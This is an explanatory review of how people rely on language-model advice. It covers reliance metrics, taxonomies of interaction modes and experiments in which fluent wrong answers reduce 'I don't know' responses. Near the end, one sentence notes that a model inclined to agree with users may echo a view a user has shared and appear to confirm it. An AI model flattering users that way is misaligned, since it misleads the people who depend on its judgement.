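# How People Work with Language Models, and How Each Way of Working Affects Reliance

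## What reliance is and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, check their own answers, talk through problems, produce whole documents and forecast events. Each of these is an interaction mode, a recurring way of dividing work between a person and a model. Much of the research on these modes concerns reliance, which is how far a person's answer or action follows the model's output.

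Suppose someone filling in a quiz believes that the Suez Canal opened in about 1880, asks a model, and gets the answer 1869. Trust is an attitude, here the person's expectation that the model will help even though they cannot be sure it will. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer could record by checking whether the person writes down 1869. The answer's correctness is separate from both, since the canal opened in 1869 whatever the person thinks of the model. Someone short of time might copy down 1869 without trusting the model, while someone who generally trusts it might still keep 1880 because they half remember the date from school. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the parallel case of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available.

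Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, or handing it a task that it does worse than the person would. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the model when following it would have given a better result, as when the quiz player keeps 1880 as their answer. Appropriate reliance is following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

### Where the definitions come from

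The vocabulary of reliance comes from earlier research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins its review of that research with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had named these failures misuse and disuse, and the terms over-reliance and under-reliance derive from those names.

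Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

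Recent experiments also suggest that trust ratings are an imperfect predictor of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but trust scores accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with either a language model or another person, and rated the models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Their final donations did not differ from those of people who talked to a human or received no advice. The paper offers the advisers' recommendations as one explanation, so participants did not necessarily ignore the advice. Still, someone who had only the ratings would have wrongly predicted a difference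 in donations.

### The advice experiment

To know whether someone relied on a model, a researcher has to know what that person would have answered alone. In the standard experiment, the participant answers a question, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Psychologists call this a judge–advisor system and used it to study advice from people long before they used it to study advice from machines. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them used this order. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI, so a result that seems to be about doctors or loan officers may come from laypeople, and the advice may not have come from a real AI.

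When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by weight on advice, which is how far the person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. If the first estimate is 40, the model's answer is 70, and the final estimate is 60, the person has moved 20 of a possible 30, so the weight on advice is 0.67. Ignoring the advice gives 0, moving halfway gives 0.5, and adopting it in full gives 1.

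People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average shifts of 32, 37 and 48 per cent for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively. Moving halfway is sensible when the two estimates are independent and about equally good, so people tend to give their own view too much weight. The literature search ended in early 2020, before chatbots were in common use, and the figures describe how people treat advice in general. The forecasting experiments in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a similar average weight of 0.38 on an "enterprise" AI's recommendation.

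Weight on advice does not take accuracy into account, which is a major limitation. In the example above, moving from 40 to 60 gives a weight of 0.67 whether the right answer is 65, in which case the error falls from 25 to 5, or 45, in which case it rises from 5 to 15. The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is small, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

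The mean weight people give to advice can also hide how they use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant who ignores the advice in 70 per cent of trials and adopts it fully in the other 30 per cent. The mean weight is 0.3, but this person never compromised between the advice and their own estimate. Earlier work on human advice had found such a mixture, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. Love and colleagues had 89 people repeatedly estimate the proportions of two colours on a screen, so that they could analyse each person separately. Simple averaging was the most common strategy. Which pattern holds seems to depend on the task.

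### Two rates in place of one

Many questions have answers that don't lie on a scale, such as whether a review is fake or a tumour is malignant. For these, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, both calculated only over questions where the person's first answer differs from the model's advice.

Suppose that in 30 cases Ana is wrong at first and the model is right, and she switches to its answer in 21 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70. In 20 other cases she is right at first and the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 12 of them. Her relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. The nine times she rejected correct advice count as under-reliance, and the eight times she followed incorrect advice count as over-reliance.

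A common alternative is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the model's. Compare Ana with Ben, who faces the same 50 disagreements:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model is right | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 15 of 30 (0.50) |
| Holds firm when the model is wrong | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 6 of 20 (0.30) |
| Final answer matches the model's | 29 of 50 (58%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
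| Final answer is correct | 33 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

Their agreement rates are identical, though Ana ends up with 12 more correct answers. The agreement rate is even less informative if it includes questions on which the person and the model agreed from the start. Adding 50 of those raises both rates to 79 per cent, although the model changed nothing in the added cases. Schemmer and colleagues leave such questions out because, when the person's first answer, the model's advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. Practice still varies, and ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review judged reliance from the advice and the final answer alone. That method classifies a person as over-relying even if they had chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the model's advice.

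Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The adviser was a text classifier, older and much simpler than a language model. It was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.6 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 71.9 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues took the high second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But these participants switched on 28.1 per cent of the bad advice and 29.6 per cent of the good advice, which suggests that they were reluctant to change their answers and hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

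A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. They changed their answers to follow 38.9 per cent of the good advice and 30.6 per cent of the bad. This looks like a modest gain in selectivity, though the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Average trust was practically the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change.

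Elsewhere the two rates have moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Whenever advice is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will raise a combined score, whether or not they have become better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due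 to chance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the model was right on a given question, because the user learns that only afterwards, if ever. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. Following the model more often than that is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance.

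The choice of definition can change the diagnosis. Ben got 21 answers right. He would have got 30 by always following the model and 20 by always keeping his own answers. Of his 29 errors, 14 came from accepting bad advice, so judged case by case, he over-relied and under-relied about equally. But if he had no way to tell from the screen which advice was bad, his best policy was to follow the model every time, and he under-relied by following it only 58 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Ana follows the model as often as Ben does, so the 12-answer gap between them is due entirely to discrimination. Telling people how accurate the model is may reduce reliance loss by correcting how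 often they follow it, but reducing discrimination loss probably requires showing the evidence more clearly or giving people a stronger reason to study it.

This account is more careful, but it requires a known payoff for every outcome and a record of what the person would have answered alone. The case-by-case definitions are still useful for counting what happened, as long as readers don't treat every instance of over-reliance as a mistake the user could have avoided.

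### Why open-ended use is harder to measure

All these measures require a first answer, a final answer and a correct answer, but ordinary chatbot use often provides none of them. For example, someone who asks for a plan for moving house may not have had a plan before. They might then keep the order of the tasks, drop two items, complain about the budget, and get a revision that contains some of their own phrases.

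A missing first answer is the easiest of these difficulties to deal with. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a choice. Participants in a trivia game saw a question and the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say that they would look the answer up later, for no points. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of choices to rely on the agent, which they preferred to measuring trust because it is observable. The wordings came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, which have since been replaced, but the method does not depend on them. It measures how people respond to the agent's tone, since participants had no answer to compare with their own knowledge.

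Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that the older measures fail more generally, because researchers designed them for systems that predict a single label. A conversation has no single point of decision. Influence builds up over many turns, and it can come from how a problem is framed as well as from explicit suggestions. Long answers also have no natural unit for measuring reliance, and a user may adopt a sentence or a line of reasoning but reject the facts beside it. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who is choosing between two options has relied on the model if they accept its argument for one and pick the other. Many of the questions people ask, such as whether to leave a job, also have no answer key.

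They propose three changes. The first is to measure how much of the model's output a person adopts, by counting the edits between the user's draft and the final text, or by measuring the similarity in meaning of sentences and paragraphs, tracked from turn to turn. The second is to judge reliance by outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later, so that over-reliance means relying on the model and failing to reach the desired result. The third is to record other behaviour alongside the answers, such as whether users open the cited sources, how confident they are, and whether they catch errors that the researchers have planted.

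Measuring similarity requires a control, because two texts about the same problem will resemble each other even if neither borrows from the other. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a model and then wrote their own advice about it. The researchers compared each participant's advice with the messages that participant had received, and with messages the same model had sent to a different participant about the same dilemma. The advice was closer to the participant's own conversation, so some words and ideas had carried over. This is evidence of reliance in the neutral sense, because borrowing good material is not an error and a similarity score doesn't measure the quality of what was borrowed.

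Planting errors in AI suggestions lets researchers measure over-reliance on an open-ended task, because some answers are then clearly wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked participants to list creative uses for a paperclip and gave them twenty ready-made AI suggestions. Ten were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and the study measured over-reliance as the number of impossible uses a participant submitted. The rules may have inflated this number, though. Participants could copy suggestions without penalty, and all they could lose by submitting a bad one was a $2 bonus for a perfect list, so some may have pasted in every suggestion.

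Of the three proposed definitions, the one based on outcomes looks the weakest. A job application can fail despite excellent advice or succeed despite poor advice, and without a comparison group nobody knows how the applicant would have done alone. The proposal makes more sense as a reason to run longer experiments with a control group than as a way to label single conversations. Researchers are also looking for signs of over-reliance during a chat. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) is one example.

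Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of widespread harm from over-reliance on language models is limited, and attribute this partly to a lack of valid measures. That is plausible, but without valid measures, researchers would also struggle to show that the problem is small.

### When the model is always wrong

Some experiments test reliance only on wrong advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, and people who could consult the model declined 3 per cent of the time. Across the conditions with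 no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it.

The advice was always wrong so that the study would measure susceptibility, meaning how readily people accept a fluent answer that happens to be false. Following a reliable adviser is sensible, so if the advice had usually been right, a fall in "I don't know" answers could have reflected good judgement.

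Average harm, by contrast, depends on how often the model is wrong in actual use, how often people follow it when it is wrong, and how much harm those mistakes do. Any gains when the model is right count against that harm. An always-wrong test fixes the error rate at 100 per cent, so people have no correct advice to gain from. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of the advice they see, whether it is right or wrong. If all of it is wrong, at most 20 per cent of their answers can be correct. If 90 per cent of it is right, at least 72 per cent will be correct, far above the 27.5 per cent that participants in these experiments managed alone.

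Marcoccia and colleagues say they were not estimating the accuracy of AI assistants. When they put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Readers cannot simply multiply the susceptibility found here by a newer model's lower error rate, because users' tendency to follow advice may change with the model's accuracy. They may stop checking a model that is nearly always right, and so miss a larger share of its errors, or stop asking one that keeps making mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues list mostly correct advice as untested.

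## How interaction modes are classified

Suppose that Leila works for a company that makes electric bicycles, and her manager wants an analysis of whether to start selling them in Portugal. She has sales figures, interview notes and access to a language model. She could do the work in at least four ways:

- She pastes all her material into a chat window, asks for a finished analysis with a recommendation, and sends the result to her manager after changing a few words.
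- She enters the same material into a form in her company's software, which turns it into a prompt, the written request that the model receives. The model returns a finished analysis, and again she changes a few words and sends it.
- She works through the analysis with the model section by section, questioning its figures, asking for options she hasn't considered and having it redo the parts she dislikes.
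- She writes the analysis herself. Along the way she asks the model for the formula for an annual growth rate, which she applies in a spreadsheet, and at the end she asks for the strongest case against her recommendation.

Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying interaction modes. Some wanted to help software designers and others wanted to track how AI is changing work, so their schemes often group Leila's four methods differently.

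### Interfaces

Gao, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Human-LLM Interaction Modes*, classified the designs of software tools. Two of them searched the 2021–2023 proceedings of four human–computer interaction conferences and found 164 papers, most of which proposed new software or techniques for working with language models. They narrowed these to 73, drew up categories from a first batch, and revised them as they coded the rest. For each category, they recorded who takes part, what the person wants and what the model gains, when the help comes, and how it works.

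The classification has four phases, based on when the help comes. In planning, the person sets the goal and the steps before the interaction starts. In facilitating, the model completes text or offers suggestions during the interaction, and the person accepts or rejects them. In iterating, the person refines an interaction that already works, for example by adjusting a saved prompt without further conversation. In testing, the person compares the responses to different versions of a prompt. Leila would be iterating if she saved the prompt that produced her Portuguese analysis and adapted it for Spain, and testing if she ran five wordings of it to see whether the recommendation changed.

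Gao and colleagues also found four modes. Standard prompting is the exchange of typed requests and replies, over one turn or many. The user interface mode adds forms, buttons or diagrams. For example, PromptMaker has separate fields for the parts of a prompt, and VISAR lets writers arrange the structure of an argument visually. In the context-based mode, the person gives the model rules, examples or a role to work from, as when a researcher supplies a codebook for labelling interview transcripts. In the fourth mode, agent facilitator, the model helps a group of people communicate, make decisions or divide up tasks.

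The name of that last mode can be misleading, because "agent" now usually means a model that uses tools such as files, browsers or code to carry out a task over many steps. The 2024 taxonomy has no separate mode for handing a long task to such an agent, and none of its 11 submodes covers this.

Under this scheme, three of Leila's four methods are standard prompting, and only the form belongs to the user interface mode. That division makes sense for a designer who is deciding what to build, but it doesn't match how much of the work Leila hands over. She hands over the whole analysis whether she pastes her material into a chat or enters it into a form, yet the scheme puts these two methods in different categories. It also groups pasting into a chat with writing the analysis herself, when she hands over very little. The categories overlap too, since someone who types "you are an experienced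 market analyst" into a chat window is both prompting in the standard way and supplying context. And because the sample consists of research papers, the number of papers in each category is weak evidence of how often people work in that mode.

### The model's role in a decision

Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, object that Gao and colleagues' taxonomy deals mainly with interfaces and prompts. They instead sorted systems by the role a designer or user gives the model when a person has a decision to make. They found 263 distinct papers by searching two databases and the references of the papers those searches returned. They kept 113, published between 2023 and 2025, including 29 about medicine. One researcher proposed codes for each paper, consulting its methods and prompts, then refined them in discussion with others.

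They ended up with 17 roles. Their table has 19 rows because two of the roles come in two variants. An explainer may give reasons for its own prediction or for one made by another program, and a knowledge checker may draw on what the model learned in training or on an outside source, such as a database of scientific articles. The 17 roles fall into six broad groups:

| What the model does | Roles |
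|---|---|
| Predicts or recommends | Model (predicts an outcome from data); role taker (answers as a doctor, say); criteria applicator (applies a guideline); user aligner (fits the answer to the user's preferences) |
| Explains | Communicator (puts a result into words for a particular audience); explainer (gives reasons for a prediction) |
| Checks | Knowledge checker (supplies or confirms facts); judge (rates output, usually from a language model) |
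| Gives a second opinion | Second opinion (adds a view on the same case); consensus generator (combines several people's or models' views) |
| Argues against | Alternative perspectives (raises overlooked options); counterargument (makes the case for the next best option); minority opinion (supports a view that few in a group hold) |
| Structures the decision | Decision scaffolder (breaks the problem into steps); implicit reasoner (points out what is relevant but withholds an answer); formalizer (turns the problem into variables and equations); data processor (labels or reformats data) |

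Chappidi and colleagues don't use these groups, but they treat some roles as subtypes of others. For example, they class minority opinion as a kind of consensus generator.

This scheme separates Leila's methods much better. When she asks for a finished analysis with a recommendation, the model makes a prediction and then explains it. When she writes the analysis herself, the model acts first as a knowledge checker and then as a source of counterarguments. One piece of work can therefore involve several roles, and 48 of the 113 papers used or tested at least two roles. The most common pair was prediction followed by explanation, as in Leila's first method.

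The main weakness is that the roles aren't all of the same kind. Most describe what the model contributes, but "role taker" describes how someone worded the prompt. Leila could tell the model to answer as a market analyst and then ask for a recommendation, a critique or a list of questions, which would leave her with very different amounts of work. The wording still matters because the role can change the model's answer, as Chappidi and colleagues found when they tried several roles on radiology reports.

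Chappidi and colleagues searched for papers on decision-making, so the scheme is of little use for classifying tasks such as writing a story or learning a language. They also required that a person review the output or interact with the system, which excluded agents designed to act without human intervention. The roles describe what designers intended, which may differ from how people use the system. For example, a designer may add an explanation so that users can weigh a prediction, but users may treat it as one more reason to accept the prediction without checking.

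### The pattern of a conversation

The Economic Index, a series of reports from Anthropic, classifies how people use the company's Claude models. An automated system analyses large samples of conversations so that Anthropic can publish totals without revealing what any individual wrote. Each conversation falls into one of five patterns.

In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user replies with brief corrections. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Both patterns are classified as automation. Three others are classified as augmentation: task iteration, in which the user and Claude develop work together over several turns; learning, in which the user asks for an explanation; and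 validation, in which the user asks for feedback on their own work.

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart because both can involve revision, such as a request to make an email more casual. They differ in how much the user contributes, which is a matter of degree, so small changes in the totals for each mode may not mean much.

The overall shares on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, have moved back and forth. Anthropic (2026), in the January report *Economic primitives*, gives figures for three months, with those for August 2025 partly implied by the changes it reports:

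| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | about 47% | about 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Directive conversations account for all of the rise in automation and all of the fall that followed. Their share rose by 12 percentage points between January and August, then fell by 7 by November, leaving it 5 points above its January level. Feedback loops, which make up the rest of automation, moved slightly in the opposite direction each time. The fall weakens the impression from August that users were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks.

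*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February 2026 because of small increases in validation and learning. The June report focuses on what Claude produces and on a survey of users, and gives no new overall shares for the five patterns. It was still the latest in the series in mid-November 2026, when Anthropic's Index page showed 26 June as its last update.

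These changes reflect more than people's habits. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged more collaborative use in late 2025. The mix of users and tasks also shifted. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent, partly because many students were on holiday and more casual users were signing up.

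The share of automation also varies by product. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation in 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Leila's form would probably use this kind of interface. Tasks sent through the interface are harder to count because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels them as distinct tasks.

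The March report compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were more likely to iterate on their work with Claude and much less likely to give it directive tasks, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier suggestion that experienced users might automate more. The longer-standing users' conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task, and about four when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

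One explanation is that people learn through practice that working with the model gets better results than handing tasks over to it. But Anthropic compared different people at one point in time instead of following the same people as they gained experience. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and those who left after getting poor results are missing from the data. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, so the measure could miss errors that neither the user nor Claude noticed.

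A transcript doesn't show what the user does with the answer after the conversation ends. If Leila asks for a complete analysis, the conversation is classified as directive whether she forwards the result at once or spends the afternoon checking it against her sales figures. The "directive" label can therefore overstate reliance, and the "augmentation" label can understate it. Someone who asks for an explanation and believes all of it may have relied on the model completely, but the conversation still counts as augmentation.

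### Who controls the work

Researchers have to follow a whole piece of work to find out what people do with the output. Steven Randazzo and colleagues did this with 244 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group for their working paper *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025). As Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI*, the consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment. They received interview notes and business data and wrote a memo to the chief executive, which the researchers scored on whether its recommendation was correct and how persuasive it was. The consultants could use GPT-4, a 2023 model, as much or as little as they wished. The researchers recorded the consultants' exchanges with it and interviewed them afterwards.

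Four members of the team, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, put the number of exchanges at nearly 5,000. They sort the consultants by who selected what needed doing and who decided how to do it:

- Centaurs, 14 per cent of the sample, kept control of both. They asked for specific facts, methods or improvements to text they had written.
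- Cyborgs, 60 per cent, chose what to do but gave the model much of the control over how. They worked with it throughout, breaking the task into parts, challenging its answers and asking it to check them.
- Self-automators, 27 per cent, gave up control of both. They put their data into one or two prompts and used what came back.

The names therefore describe how people divide the work, and someone who uses the model constantly may still be a cyborg. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, a summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44 per cent of the self-automators submitted the model's output unchanged and the rest made only superficial edits. The summary also describes a centaur who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, as Leila does in her fourth method.

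Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. The consultants chose their own styles, so these results don't show that working like a centaur helps people avoid the model's mistakes. Consultants who already knew how to analyse the data may have been more likely both to keep control and to get the right answer. The centaur group was also small, with about 34 people. An experiment that assigned people to styles at random would provide better evidence.

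The two yes-or-no questions make four combinations, but nobody in the study fitted the one in which the model chooses what to do and the person decides how. Candelon and colleagues take this as a sign that people who give up control over what to do also tend to give up control over how. A simpler explanation may be that the consultants already had an assignment and the model only responded to their requests, so it had little opportunity to direct them. Chappidi and colleagues' decision scaffolder comes close to the missing combination when it lays out the steps and leaves the person to carry them out.

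Other schemes place control on a single scale of autonomy. Chappidi and colleagues arrange their 17 roles between human and AI control. Role takers and judges are near the AI end because they usually produce a final decision or prediction that a person can accept as is. Communicators, knowledge checkers and consensus generators are further from it because people have to interpret what they produce. Data processors and implicit reasoners are towards the human end because they only do intermediate steps. *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of systems from chat interfaces to tool-using agents, classifies autonomy alongside the mechanisms of interaction. Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5.

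A scale makes it easy to compare very different systems, but it doesn't show which decisions the person has given up. Control is shared if Leila chooses the sections and the model writes them, or if the model chooses the sections and Leila writes them, so both arrangements might fall near the middle of the scale. The mistakes to look for are different, though. Leila should worry about what the model has written in the first case and what it has left out of the plan in the second.

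Roles can also combine in ways that shift control. Chappidi and colleagues place data processing near the human end of their scale, but they point out that preparing data involves judgements that affect later results. If a model is used to sort which of Leila's interview notes count as complaints about price, its output has already shaped her recommendation.

### One task under every scheme

The schemes classify Leila's four methods as follows:

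| How Leila works | Interface | Model's role | Conversation | Working style | Model's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes in her material and sends the result | Standard prompting | Model, explainer | Directive | Self-automator | High |
| Fills in a form and sends the result | User interface | Model, explainer | Directive | Self-automator | High |
| Develops each section in dialogue | Standard prompting | Decision scaffolder, alternative perspectives | Task iteration | Cyborg | Medium |
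| Writes it herself, asking for a formula and objections | Standard prompting | Knowledge checker, counterargument | Learning or validation | Centaur | Low |

Only the interface column separates the first two methods, and it puts the first in the same category as the last two. The other columns agree more closely, partly because each of the four methods is a clear case. They differ more when the case is less clear. If Leila asks for a finished analysis and then recalculates every figure by hand, the conversation is still directive, but she no longer fits the description of a self-automator. If she asks for the formula and later asks for objections in the same chat, the Economic Index has to give the whole conversation one label, while Chappidi and colleagues' scheme can record both roles.

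The schemes describe use but do not measure reliance. If the model overstated the size of the Portuguese market by half, every label in the first row would stay the same, whether or not Leila would have made the same mistake alone. Standard measures of reliance start from the person's own first answer, which the labels leave out.

The final text alone also cannot show which mode a person used. Candelon and colleagues note that a self-automator who accepts the first answer and a cyborg who accepts the tenth look identical to an employer who records only acceptance or editing rates. Tracking how the text changes from turn to turn, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, would distinguish the two.

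### What matters for reliance

Across these schemes, four features of a mode seem most likely to affect reliance: whether the person or the model judges first, which of them leads, how much the person delegates, and what the person can inspect. These features can vary independently, so a single label rarely describes all four.

If Leila makes up her mind before she sees the model's answer, she has her own view to compare it with. In her fourth method, she already has a recommendation to weigh the objections against, but when she pastes everything in, she may never form a view of her own. The labels only partly reflect this difference. A counterargument usually requires an initial decision to argue against, but a second opinion can come before or after the person forms their own. Whether the person has shared their view with the model also matters, because a model that tends to agree with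 people may repeat that view and appear to confirm it.

Whoever leads decides which questions to ask. If the model plans the analysis around commuters, Leila could verify every figure and still overlook the companies that rent bicycles to tourists, because checking individual statements doesn't reveal a missing topic. Her employer may also have made some of these choices for her. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews about 58 companies' use of Claude, covers both automation directed by management and experiments that start lower in the organization. An employee whose company has replaced the chat window with a form may have little say in how much work to hand over to the model.

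The more work a person hands over to a model, the more errors they could accept at once. If each factual statement from a model has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a single answer, such as a formula, has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. An analysis with 40 such statements has a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of containing at least one error. With a better model that is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Real errors often depend on one another, because one wrong market size can spoil every figure calculated from it, but longer outputs still leave more room for error. A person who accepts a long document as a whole decides to rely on many statements at once, probably without noticing most of those decisions.

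Finally, Leila can only catch errors in what she can examine. She can test a growth formula on numbers for which she knows the answer, and check a sales figure if the model gives its source. A bare statement that the market will grow by 6 per cent a year gives her nothing to check. An explanation may help less than it appears to, because the reasons a model gives need not be the ones that produced its answer. Chappidi and colleagues note that many of the papers they reviewed did not evaluate this.

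Time also limits how much people can inspect, even when everything is visible. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees responded by monitoring the process and building tools to make the agents' work easier to see. These tools may help employees find the output that most needs their attention, but employees then have to rely on the tools as well.

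## Reading answers that were requested or simply appear

In the simplest interaction mode, a person reads an answer from a model and decides what to do with it. Suppose Omar wants to know which of two cars has more luggage space. He might ask a chatbot or use a search engine that shows an AI summary above the links even if he didn't ask for one. Either way, he sees a figure for each car, perhaps with an explanation and sources. He can then accept the answer, check it or ignore it.

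Unless Omar already knows the cars, he can't tell from the figures alone whether they are right. He has to go by what else is on the screen, such as how confident the wording is, whether the explanation makes sense and whether the links are useful. He accepts a wrong answer when it looks as good as a right one and he doesn't check it. He may also reject a right answer because it came with nothing to support it.

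### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who disregards a model's answer may have to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues used a film quiz to measure how often people admit this when a model offers advice that is nearly always wrong. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 314 people answered the six questions, and some could send each question to the model, Step 3.5 Flash. People without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people with access to it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a second experiment with 310 people used recorded answers instead of live ones. In that experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers was 44 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it.

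The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. The third experiment asked people how confident they were. The fourth dropped the confidence question, which might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payments before every question. The fifth repeated the fourth, except that the advice appeared automatically.

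| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (advice on request) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third (advice on request) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (advice on request) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth (advice on request) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (advice displayed) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
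| Fifth (advice displayed) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, the advice raised wrong answers from about 40 to 88 per cent of the total. "I don't know" answers fell by 30 percentage points and correct answers by 17, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

Most participants probably copied what they saw. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white football kit, matched answers that the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who copied every recorded answer would therefore have scored about 11 per cent on average, and participants with AI scored between 7 and 11 per cent when no money was at stake.

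Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In the fourth experiment, they requested it for an average of 5.27 of the six questions when no money was at stake, so displaying it automatically could not have shown them much more advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to requested or displayed advice, so the comparison is between two separate experiments.

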